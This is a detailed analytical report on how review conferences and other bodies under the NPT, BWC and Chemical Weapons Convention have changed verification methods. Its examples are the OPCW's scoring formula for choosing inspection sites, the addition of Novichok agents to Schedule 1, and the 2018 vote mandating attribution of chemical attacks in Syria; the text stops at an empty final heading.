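# Review conferences as the place to revise arms control verification methods, and whether their cycle suits AI

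## What is a review conference, and what can it change about verification?

A review conference is a meeting of all the parties to a treaty, usually every five years, at which they examine how the treaty is working. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, all have them. Richard Guthrie observed in CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023) that negotiators write a treaty around the concerns of their own time, and governments then have to apply it as science, technology and politics change.

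The technology that inspectors must check changes over time, as does the technology they check it with, so a review conference looks like the natural place to update verification methods. It is also an obvious model for anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), where chips and training methods change within months. How well the model works depends first on what the parties have the legal power to do when they meet, which differs a good deal between the three treaties.

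### Verification and the bodies behind it

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping to a treaty, using declarations, inspections, measurements and analysis. Of the three treaties, the CWC has the fullest system. Each government declares its relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty, when it joins and then every year. *Preparing for Success at the Fifth Review Conference of the CWC* (Ghionis, Kelle and Garzón Maceda, 2023), a guide for diplomats published by the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that OPCW staff review the declarations and send inspectors to selected plants to confirm that nothing prohibited is going on there. If doubts remain after talks with the government concerned, the staff must report them to a council of states, which can ask the government to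 fix the problem by a set date. The council can also take the case to the full membership or, if it is grave and urgent, directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

A change of method can alter which plants a government must declare, how the staff choose which of them to inspect, what inspectors measure on site, or how analysts compare the results with the declaration.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* splits responsibility among three organs. All member states belong to the Conference of the States Parties and have one vote each. The Conference meets every year, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and may take up any question within the scope of the treaty. It also elects the 41 states on the Executive Council for two-year terms, under a regional formula that favours countries with large chemical industries. Between Conference sessions, the Council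 supervises the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors and carries out verification.

The NPT has no organs of its own. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the article in full. Each state negotiates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in line with the agency's statute and safeguards system. The IAEA is a separate organisation with its own inspectors and its own governing council, the Board of Governors. Diplomats at an NPT review conference can discuss the agency's work, but they do not govern it.

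The BWC has no inspectorate. In *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021) write that the regime has no permanent structure and no legally binding verification. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult the other parties under Article V or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty's permanent staff is an Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created at their 2006 review conference and which had three members in 2021. The unit ceases to exist if the parties do not renew its mandate.

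### The legal basis and rhythm of reviews

Only the CWC has a repeating five-year review cycle by default. Under paragraph 22 of Article VIII, the Conference must hold special sessions to review the treaty no later than a year after its fifth and tenth years in force, and then every five years "unless otherwise decided upon". These sessions took place in 2003, 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023.

Article VIII(3) of the NPT requires only one conference, five years after entry into force. After that, a majority of the parties may obtain further conferences at five-year intervals by submitting a proposal to the depositary governments, the three states that keep the treaty's formal papers. Article XII of the BWC also requires only one conference, five years after entry into force or sooner if a majority asks for it. The parties decided later to hold the other BWC conferences. The Fifth BWC Review Conference's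 *Final Report* (2001) reproduces their 1996 decision to hold a fifth conference, and in 2011 they decided to hold one at least every five years.

The five-year cycle is thus more a habit than a legal limit, and the CWC's parties in particular do not have to wait for it. Their Conference meets every year. It must also hold a special session, normally within 30 days of the request, if the Executive Council asks for one or if a member does so with the support of a third of the membership.

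The clauses also differ on technology. Those in the CWC and BWC require a review to take account of new scientific and technological developments, while the NPT clause does not. Even so, Revill and colleagues found that the BWC parties had never really carried out a systematic, in-depth review of the science at their review conferences.

Under the CWC, a review conference is legally a session of the same Conference that meets every year, with the same members, voting rule and powers. It differs in its agenda, which covers the whole operation of the treaty over several years and gives governments a chance to set longer-term priorities.

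### Three levels of change

How much a review conference can do about verification depends on where the rule is written. The harder route is amendment, which changes the treaty text and needs the treaty's full approval procedure. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a separate Amendment Conference may consider an amendment, and it meets only if a third of the parties support further consideration. To pass, the amendment needs positive votes from a majority of all the parties and no votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it before it takes effect for anyone. Changing the rules for challenge inspections, in which one party demands an inspection of another at short notice, would require an amendment. These rules are in an annex, but the negotiators expressly barred changes to them by any simpler procedure.

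The other two treaties have different amendment rules. An NPT amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA Board of Governors at the time. A BWC amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties. A review conference cannot amend any of the three treaties by writing new words into its conclusions. It can recommend an amendment, but governments must then start the separate amendment procedure.

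An annex change revises a treaty's technical annex through a simpler procedure than amendment. The CWC allows it for administrative and technical matters and for all changes to its Annex on Chemicals, which lists the chemicals that trigger declarations and inspections. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to those lists this way. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council then recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved without a conference. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. One government can therefore block an amendment, but it cannot block an annex change on its own. The wording does not rule out a review conference as that next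 session, though an annual session will usually come sooner.

The remaining level is the operating method, which is how a verification body does its work within the existing text. For example, in 2011 the Executive Council agreed on guidelines for determining each year's inspections of chemical industry. The guidelines required no ratification and did not change the treaty or its annexes.

A CWC review conference has its greatest legal power at this level, where it can decide for itself. It is a session of the Conference, which may issue guidelines to the Council and the Secretariat. But changes at this level least need a review conference, because an annual session has the same power and the Council can act on its own, as it did in 2011. Article VIII also gives the OPCW a standing duty, not tied to the review cycle, to consider how its verification could use advances in science and technology.

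Under the NPT, the IAEA decides its own operating methods, so a review conference can only make recommendations. The BWC has no verification body, but its parties can agree on practices for themselves. The main example is the confidence-building measures, which they agreed on at their second and third review conferences in 1986 and 1991. Under these measures, the parties submit information every year, without inspections.

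### What a final document is worth

A successful review conference ends with a final document, the agreed text in which the parties record their assessment, recommendations and decisions. In BWC final documents, which are typical, one part goes through the treaty article by article and records "additional understandings and agreements", which either interpret a provision or give guidance on how to carry it out. Since 2002 another part has set out decisions and recommendations for the coming years. Sims (2001), in *The Functions of the BTWC Review Conferences*, describes how the article-by-article part grew as drafters started from the previous final declaration and added whatever new language the parties could accept.

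Decisions made at a review conference have some legal weight, but it is limited. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning. A decision by a conference of parties can amount to such an agreement, according to a draft conclusion in the International Law Commission's *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-sixth session*. The Commission is the UN's expert body on the development of international law. Its *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) treats such agreements as "authentic" evidence of what a treaty means, but not necessarily as legally binding, though the parties can make a binding interpretation if they intend to. Sims calls the commitments in BWC final declarations "politically binding", which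 is probably the best short description. Other governments can hold a state to them, but breaking one is not in itself a breach of the treaty.

A final document has more force inside the OPCW, because Article VIII of the CWC requires the Executive Council to act in conformity with the Conference's recommendations, decisions and guidelines, and to see that they are carried out. The Council would therefore have to follow an instruction about inspections in a CWC final document. The same instruction in an NPT final document might influence the IAEA, since it would express the opinion of a great many governments, but the IAEA would have no duty to follow it.

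Governments nearly always try to adopt final documents by consensus, meaning without a formal objection from any party present, so a single party can block adoption. The CWC allows a vote if the parties cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance. The chair must first defer the vote for 24 hours and keep seeking consensus, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Parties have used that rule at annual sessions, but as of early 2023 they had never used it at a review conference, according to Ghionis and colleagues. When consensus failed in 2018, the chair issued a report of the proceedings in place of a final document. Russia blocked consensus on the final document at the 2023 conference (Albalawi and Burck 2023, *The Pursuit of Consensus*).

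There are reasons to avoid a vote even when the rules permit one. Ghionis and colleagues expect that the outvoted states would keep contesting the document, and that a vote would deepen the divisions it was meant to overcome. Under the law of treaty interpretation, a text that all the parties accept is also good evidence of what they jointly understand the treaty to mean, but the evidence is much weaker if a third of them opposed the text.

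Under this custom, a disagreement about another issue can block a passage on inspection methods that nobody disputes. BWC review conferences work towards a single final document, so proposals on different issues have to form a balanced package, as CBW Events pointed out before the 2022 conference. At the 2026 NPT conference the main dispute was over Iran, and when the president then asked for agreement only on strengthening the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

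### Decided, mandated, endorsed or nothing

The parties at a review conference can respond to a verification method in four ways. They can decide on a change themselves, with no further decision needed from another body, as they did with the BWC's yearly information returns. They can give a named body or group a mandate to work out a change. In 2022, for example, the BWC parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects", in a decision quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). They can endorse a change that a council, a secretariat or the IAEA has already made, which can protect the method from later challenge. Finally, they can do nothing.

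A general call for stronger verification does not count as a change if it names no method, body or task. Neither does a chair's report, even a detailed one, because the parties have not adopted it. Where a new method would require an amendment, the most a review conference can deliver is a mandate to pursue one.

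## Did review conferences change how chemical plants are chosen for inspection?

The CWC itself gave its first review conference the job of improving one part of verification, the inspection of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). These are declared plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the treaty's lists. Paragraph 26 of Part IX of the Verification Annex required the parties to re-examine the rules for inspecting these plants at that conference and recommend improvements. Review conferences were therefore more likely to change verification methods here than elsewhere.

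OCPFs make up most of the industry that the OPCW inspects. At the end of 2024, 4,441 OCPFs in 80 countries were open to inspection, compared with 631 facilities that handle listed chemicals, according to the OPCW (2025). Inspectors visited 137 OCPFs that year, or about 3%. At that rate they would need more than 30 years to visit each one once, so it matters which ones they pick. A government could in principle use a pesticide plant with flexible equipment to make a nerve agent, while a plant that makes one bulk solvent all year is of much less interest.

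Part IX leaves OPCW staff some freedom in choosing. They must select plants at random, but paragraph 11 lists three factors that should weight the draw:

- (a) an equitable geographical distribution of inspections
- (b) what the staff know about each plant and its activities
- (c) proposals from member states, on a basis that the states still had to agree on

The annex also limits inspections to two a year at any one site. Each country's yearly limit is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. The declared sites counted are OCPFs and sites that make Schedule 3 chemicals (the listed chemicals with the widest commercial use). A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more can receive at most 20.

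### What the parties did in 2003

The parties took up the task at the 2003 review conference, but they had little experience to draw on. OCPF inspections had begun only in May 2000, and inspectors had completed 97 of them by the end of 2002. In the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2003), the parties concluded that these inspections were useful and increased confidence in what member states' chemical industries were doing. They were less happy with the way the staff chose plants. The selection formula did not use all the treaty's weighting factors, they wrote, and "must be further improved". They agreed on a need to:

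- apply every part of the selection mechanism in paragraph 11
- reach early agreement on the basis for member states' proposals, for instance a regional one
- carry out more OCPF inspections as far as future budgets allowed, taking account of the plants' technical characteristics and of trends in science and technology
- review how inspectors conduct the visits

They then asked the Executive Council to keep working on these points with the staff and to bring recommendations to the Conference "at an early date". Paragraph 26 had called for recommendations, but the parties mostly listed work for the Council to do. They set no deadline, proposed no formula and left the text of Part IX unchanged. They also confirmed that the treaty had struck a valid overall balance in its treatment of the chemical industry.

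One item on the list, an increase in OCPF inspections, did happen. The OPCW carried out roughly 36 a year up to the end of 2002. The 2011 budget provided for 127, and inspectors conducted 169 in 2014. But member states approved these numbers in the OPCW's regular budgets, as anticipated in the 2003 text, so the increase was at most partly due to the review conference.

### From the formula of 2000 to the method of 2012

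The staff had a way of ranking plants before the 2003 conference. In 2000 they wrote a formula called A14, which used governments' declarations to estimate how relevant each OCPF was to the treaty's aims.

The next change came in 2007, when the Director-General introduced a modified selection method. Governments had been worried about the existing method's effectiveness, according to a leaked US State Department cable (2009). The Director-General drew on the Industry Cluster, informal consultations in which member states discuss industry inspections, and told the Council that the new method would apply only until governments agreed on a definitive one. The staff used it to choose plants for the inspections of 2008 to 2011.

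The second review conference met in April 2008, when the 2007 method was already in use. The parties noted that it would be desirable to direct OCPF inspections towards facilities more relevant to the treaty, but they did not specify a method, assign the work to anyone or set a date.

The work that led to the next revision took place in the Council, as the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes. In February and April 2010 the Council recognised the need to direct industry inspections to the most relevant sites. It then appointed two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, to lead a consultation on site selection. In June 2011 they recommended that the Director-General modify the interim method to target inspections better, without asking governments to declare more information. In July the Council noted their report and asked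 for a yearly account of how the new method performed. The Director-General published the method in September, and staff began using it to choose plants for inspection in January 2012.

The ambassadors' recommendation took about seven months to reach the inspectors. By then, almost nine years had passed since the 2003 conference asked for recommendations at an early date.

The OPCW's *Updated Assessment of a Methodology* (2013) records that the Council itself adopted a method for Schedule 3 plants in December 1999. It could have done the same for OCPFs, but it let the Director-General act. The Council's guidelines of October 2011, a month after the new method, called for inspections to reach at least 50%, and preferably 60%, of the countries with inspectable chemical industry.

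### How the A15 score works

The 2012 method gives every OCPF a score called A15, which the staff calculate from five factors multiplied together.

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
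| P | Whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if yes; 1 if no |
| G | The type of product | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product group |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if inspectors have not visited in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years since the last visit, divided by 10 |

P and G make the most difference to a site's score. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine matter because they occur in the classic chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. The product groups with a G of 7 include pesticides and pharmaceuticals. M is higher for a medium-sized producer than for a very large one, presumably because the largest plants tend to make one bulk product in equipment that is hard to use for anything else. A lowers the score of a site that inspectors have visited recently, and a visit three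 years ago leaves it at 30% of its full value.

Take a site with two plants, an output of 5,000 tonnes a year, a product group worth 3 and no inspection in the past ten years. If neither plant makes chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, the product is 2 × 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 18. If one of them does, it is 126. The OPCW treats scores below 10 as low relevance, scores from 10 up to 100 as medium and scores of 100 or more as high, so that one fact moves the site from the medium group to the high one. (The formula also contains an exponent of 1.5, which can only push these two scores upwards, and not far enough to lift the first site out of the medium group.)

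A15 differs from the A14 formula of 2000 only in G. The staff reassigned product groups among G's three values after comparing the scores with what inspectors had found on site. The larger change in 2012 was in how the staff used the scores.

### From scores to inspections

Under the 2007 method, the staff used a single pool to select among the plants that inspectors had not yet visited. Since 2012 they have divided each country's unvisited plants into thirds by score. The top thirds from every country go into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Plants already visited go into pool D.

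The Director-General decides each year what share of inspections to keep for repeat visits, and the rest are split 85% to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The 2011 budget allowed 127 OCPF inspections. If 5% are kept for repeat visits, as they were from 2005 to 2011, about 121 remain, with some 103 going to pool A, 12 to pool B and 6 to pool C. If 15% are kept, as the staff assumed when they forecast the results of the new method, 108 remain, with about 92 going to pool A, 11 to pool B and 5 to pool C.

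The small numbers for pools B and C are meant to deter cheating. If inspectors never went to low-scoring plants, a government that wanted to cheat would know where to do it.

The staff then draw plants at random from each pool, using two sets of points for each country to set the odds. Geographical points equal 1 + √n/2, where n is the number of plants the country has in the pool. Technical points equal 1 + √S/2, where S is the sum of those plants' A15 scores. The country's chance in each draw is the average of its share of all the geographical points and its share of all the technical points. Within the country, the geographical half of that chance is divided equally among the plants, and the technical half is divided in proportion to their A15 scores.

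The square roots favour countries with few plants, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a pool contains only plants from country X, which has 4 plants with a score of 25 each, and country Y, which has 100 plants with a score of 100 each. X gets 2 geographical points and 6 technical points, while Y gets 6 and 51. In each draw, X then has a chance of about 18% and Y about 82%, which works out to 4.4% for each plant in X and 0.8% for each plant in Y. A plant in X is more than five times as likely to be chosen as one in Y, although its score is only a quarter as high.

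This follows from the treaty, which requires both an equitable geographical spread and attention to the plants themselves. These requirements conflict when a few countries have most of the relevant plants.

### Did inspections move to more relevant plants?

Review conferences did change how plants are chosen, though by less than OPCW staff had forecast. In 2011 the staff expected 54% of inspections to take place at high-relevance sites. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2015) puts the share at 47% for 2014, the method's third year, when such sites made up 17% of those open to inspection. The share had dropped to 26% by 2018, according to the OPCW's report of the same title (2019), and later partly recovered.

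| Year | High-relevance sites as a share of all inspectable OCPFs | Share of OCPF inspections at those sites | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | 47% | Inspections carried out |
| 2018 | 16% | 26% | Inspections carried out |
| 2021 | 22% | 37% | Inspection plan |
| 2022 | 22% | 40% | Inspection plan |

The last two rows show planned inspections because the pandemic disrupted the actual visits. Inspectors carried out only 38 of the 162 OCPF inspections in the 2021 budget, according to the OPCW's performance report for that year (2022). The 2022 budget covered 110 inspections, but the staff again assessed a full plan of 162.

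The drop between 2014 and 2018 resulted partly from the method's early success. Inspectors had been visiting high-scoring plants at a higher rate than others, and each visit moved a plant out of pools A to C, so fewer high-scoring plants remained there each year. The national caps also contributed, because when the draw gave a country more inspections than its cap allowed, the staff reassigned the extra ones to other countries, often to plants with lower scores.

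The score also affects selection less than its detail suggests. It largely determines which pool a plant goes into, and in 2022 the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. But the staff found that it had little influence on which plants were selected within a pool. Low-relevance sites made up 14% of pool A in 2021 but 24% of the sites selected from it. The square roots probably explain much of this, since they favour countries with few plants. Another reason is that pool A includes the top third of each country's plants, however low their scores are.

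In the 2022 report, OPCW staff wrote in one paragraph that the method had led them to select relatively more low-relevance sites, and in another that it had led them to select relatively fewer. According to the figures, high-relevance sites received well over their proportional share of inspections in all four years. But relevance is the OPCW's own estimate, which nobody can test against actual cheating at these plants.

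The method met the lower of the Council's two targets for geographic coverage. According to the most recent of these OPCW performance reports (2023), the 2021 plan covered 44 of the 79 countries with inspectable industry (56%), and the 2022 plan covered 42 (53%). The staff originally expected OCPF inspections to reach only 32 countries a year, but they reached 47 in 2014.

### Adjustments since 2012

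OPCW staff have kept adjusting the method. The share of inspections reserved for repeat visits rose from 5% in 2011 to 15% in 2013 and 20% in 2014. In 2014 the staff also described a new approach to mixed sites, which fall under more than one set of inspection rules. If inspectors have visited such a site under one set, it counts as already inspected under the others in the draw, so it should come up less often. The OPCW was still selecting plants this way in 2024.

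In 2019 the staff changed the method again to make quick return visits less likely. Some governments had complained in the Industry Cluster that inspectors were returning to the same plants too soon, and the number of countries receiving OCPF inspections had fallen from 47 in 2016 to 40 in 2018. The plan for 2020 covered 46 countries, and the average gap between visits to the same plant grew considerably.

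The selection method may soon need another revision. In 2023 the staff reported that three-quarters of the countries with inspectable OCPFs had few or no unvisited plants left, and that another 15 countries would join them within a few years. Only four or five countries would still have many unvisited plants. Pools A, B and C would then consist mainly of plants in those countries, where the caps limit the number of inspections.

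### Why the method is still interim

The 2012 method uses two of the three weighting factors in paragraph 11. It leaves out the third, proposals from member states, because the states have never agreed on how their proposals should count. The Director-General gave this as the reason for keeping the word "interim" in 2011. The OPCW was still using the word in March 2023, after more than eleven years of using the method. In 2024 the Industry Cluster again had the performance of OCPF site selection on its agenda.

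Agreement is difficult because a government that could propose plants for inspection could try to send inspectors to a rival's factories, and its own industry would face the same risk. The 2003 conference's mention of a regional basis suggests that groups of countries could make the proposals instead, but each group would still have to decide whose plants to name.

The lack of agreement has done limited practical harm. The Director-General could change how the staff used the information they had, but the ambassadors' recommendation ruled out asking governments for more. Better data on what each plant can make would probably improve the selection more than another adjustment to the formula, but governments would have to agree to supply it. On the other hand, the interim label has probably made the method easier to revise. No government had to accept the method as the final interpretation of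 paragraph 11, so the staff could change it in 2012 and 2019 without reopening the argument over that paragraph.

### Were the conferences irrelevant, or did they give political cover?

The dates suggest that the review conferences had little to do with how plants are chosen. The staff wrote A14 three years before the first one. The 2007 method was already in use when the second one met, and the Director-General based the 2012 method on the recommendation of two ambassadors the Council had appointed. The 2019 change came after a review conference that failed to agree on a final document. The staff also did not need a conference's permission, since paragraph 11 makes them responsible for selecting plants.

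The conferences may still have helped. The Director-General was provisionally settling a question that the treaty reserves in part for governments, and any change in targeting means more inspections for some countries' plants. Such a step is easier to defend with a text that all the parties have accepted. The Director-General's 2011 note cites the 2008 conference in its background section, before it cites the Council's statements from 2010. Those statements use much the same language as the conference did about relevance to the treaty's "object and purpose", so the 2008 wording may have shaped what the Council was willing to say.

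The 2008 conference probably gave the Director-General some political cover, but the Council gave better cover. It had called twice in 2010 for better targeting and had set up the consultation that produced the recommendation. Without the 2008 sentence, the 2012 method would very likely have looked the same and arrived at about the same time.

The 2003 conference is harder to defend, because the treaty had given it a specific task. The parties identified faults in the selection method, but the fix they asked for depended on an agreement about member states' proposals that they never reached. The Director-General improved the targeting of inspections by going ahead without it.

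## How did the chemical weapons treaty make its other verification changes?

The OPCW's staff and Executive Council changed how the organization picks which chemical plants to inspect. Two other major verification changes of the past decade also came from outside the review conferences. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted to let the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, and in November 2019 an annual session added new nerve agents to the treaty's lists.

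### The steps of an annex change

Article XV of the CWC sets a time limit for most steps of the annex-change procedure. After a member state submits a proposal, the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate its consequences, and the Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. The parties then have 90 days to object to the recommendation, whether it is to adopt or reject the proposal. If a party objects, the Conference decides at its next session whether to adopt the change and whether it is administrative or technical enough to qualify for this procedure. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council or the Conference sets a different period.

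If the Council uses its full 90 days and nobody objects, a change takes effect about a year after the proposal. The first change to the lists took much longer.

### From the Salisbury poisoning to Schedule 1

Schedule 1, the list with the strictest rules, covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. It stayed the same from 1997 to 2020 and did not include the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020).

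The review process considered Novichok agents once, in 2011, when the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board was preparing its report for the 2013 review conference. According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, no information available at the time could confirm the published claims about the agents.

On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. An OPCW team took samples, and OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In April Guatemala asked whether the case might warrant changing the lists, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a change. But as Kelle points out, the governments calling for a change had not fully appreciated that only a member state can start the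 procedure. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a formal proposal in October, 226 days after the poisoning.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submit their proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends adoption | 90 |
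| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

The procedure took 600 days, or nearly 20 months, and the whole response to the poisoning took two years and three months. Everyone used almost all the time they had. The Director-General finished one day before the deadline, the Council finished on the last day, and Russia objected with about five days to spare. Without the objection, the change could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

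Russia made a competing five-part proposal, dated 29 November 2018 according to the decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The Council rejected the whole proposal in February 2019, largely because OPCW staff had found that the chemicals in the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the three countries' proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's, so both proposals went to the annual session in November.

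At the end of April Russia offered to merge the two texts. The three sponsors refused and insisted that the Conference decide on each separately. In September Russia dropped the fifth part, and two months later the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The three sponsors' proposal added two large families of Novichok agents. Russia's added one more Novichok and two families of carbamates, nerve agents chemically unrelated to Novichoks that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons.

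A two-thirds vote was available if the talks failed, which probably explains why the sponsors felt able to refuse a merger and why Russia dropped the part of its package that could not win support. Russia could delay the change and get some of its own chemicals onto the list, but it could not stop the others from acting.

The 2018 review conference met from 21 to 30 November, while the Director-General was still evaluating the three countries' proposal, and it had nothing to decide under the procedure.

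### What the new entries changed

Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the CWC bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for harm, whether or not it is on a list. Listing affects declarations and inspections. Under the treaty a country may make Schedule 1 chemicals in declarable amounts only at one small-scale facility, one facility for protective purposes, and laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains what a government must do if any of these sites works with the newly listed chemicals:

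- declare the site's location and give a detailed technical description
- report every year on the site's past activities and its plans for the following year
- notify the OPCW of any transfer of the chemicals to another member state
- conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections of a new site will work, and accept a first inspection as soon as possible after declaring it

Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, are exempt.

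The treaty does not explain how to apply these rules to a site that was already working with a chemical when the chemical was added to the list, so OPCW staff worked out much of what the Conference's change to the list meant in practice. They gave governments until 2 October 2020, the deadline for reporting plans for 2021, to declare such sites. They also decided that if inspectors found that a government had left work with the new chemicals out of its report for 2020, they would record the omission and keep the file open until the government corrected it.

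States did not have to declare sites that no longer existed by June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz note that this could benefit Russia, which announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany. Former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated there.

Inspectors also need reference data to recognise a chemical in a sample. In March 2021 and March 2022, the Council approved additions to the OPCW's analytical database covering the new chemicals, at least nine months after the listing took effect.

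In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with another nerve agent. Kelle reports that its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals, but that it was not on any of the treaty's lists. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned of gaps that would let a government develop close relatives of a listed agent, and had recommended adding more families. A list of families covers more than a list of single chemicals, but a chemist can still design an agent that falls outside it. The treaty's general ban still applies to such an agent, but the routine declarations and inspections for Schedule 1 do not.

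### The vote on identifying attackers

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could determine whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but it did not identify who was responsible. A joint OPCW-UN body investigated who was responsible from 2015 until November 2017, when the members of the Security Council could not agree to renew the body's mandate. Several important cases were still open, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

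Supporters of a new mandate took the matter to the OPCW, where Britain and its partners requested a special session in a letter of 29 May 2018. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 countries approved the request, meeting the treaty's requirement of a third of the membership. A British government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) describes the session as the first at a member's request since 2002.

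The session met on 26 and 27 June. Britain and 30 other countries proposed a decision, which the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) sets out in full. The decision instructs the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria whenever the fact-finding mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint body has not issued a report. It also allows the Director-General to send experts to any member state that asks for help investigating an attack on its own territory.

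Opponents proposed five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the decision by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). Another 26 countries abstained, as McLeish records in *Chemical weapons*. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, which was 71 out of 106. If abstentions had counted, it would have failed with 62%.

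The losing side argued that the Conference had gone beyond the treaty. In *Explanation of Vote*, Syria's ambassador, Al-Sabbagh (2018), said the decision had no legal basis and gave a technical organisation the authority to carry out criminal investigations. Iran argued that the treaty had never given this task to the Director-General or the staff. The Russian Foreign Ministry made the argument most fully in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). It held that assigning blame is part of the power to take coercive measures against states, which belongs only to the UN Security Council, and that the OPCW could acquire such a function only through an amendment under Article XV.

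The supporters relied on the Conference's powers under Article VIII, which include overseeing how the parties carry out the treaty. They also cited a paragraph of the Verification Annex that requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The decision uses similar language about the weapons' "origin", presumably to present attribution as an extension of work the staff already did.

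The disagreement is over whether naming an attacker is a new obligation for the parties or a new operating method for the staff. The supporters have the better argument on the Conference's powers, which are very broad, but reporting evidence about a weapon's origin does differ from naming the government that used it. The answer also decided which side would win, because a single vote against defeats an amendment, and requiring an amendment would therefore have given Syria and Russia a veto.

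The supporters' view has prevailed in practice. The Director-General set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In January 2023, for example, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian military had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

Funding this work took more votes. In October 2018 opponents of the decision objected to the related lines in the OPCW's draft budget. The Council voted 27 to 5 for the budget, with 8 abstentions, but this fell one vote short of the required two-thirds of its 41 members. In November the annual session rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review how the OPCW was carrying out the June decision, then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27.

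The mandate to name attackers still covers only Syria. The June decision describes independent investigations by the Secretariat as useful for identifying the perpetrators of all chemical attacks, but the Director-General told the annual session in November 2025 that this was only a principle and that member states would have to decide on any other country case by case. The Director-General believed the Conference would never have agreed in 2018 to a mandate covering all member states.

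The parties adopted the decision 29 days after the request for a session. The Director-General's first report on carrying it out, *Initial Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (OPCW, 2018), followed 30 days later. The regular review conference was five months away and would have had the same legal power, but no review conference had ever voted on a matter of substance, and this decision could not pass without a vote.

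### What became of the 2013 recommendations

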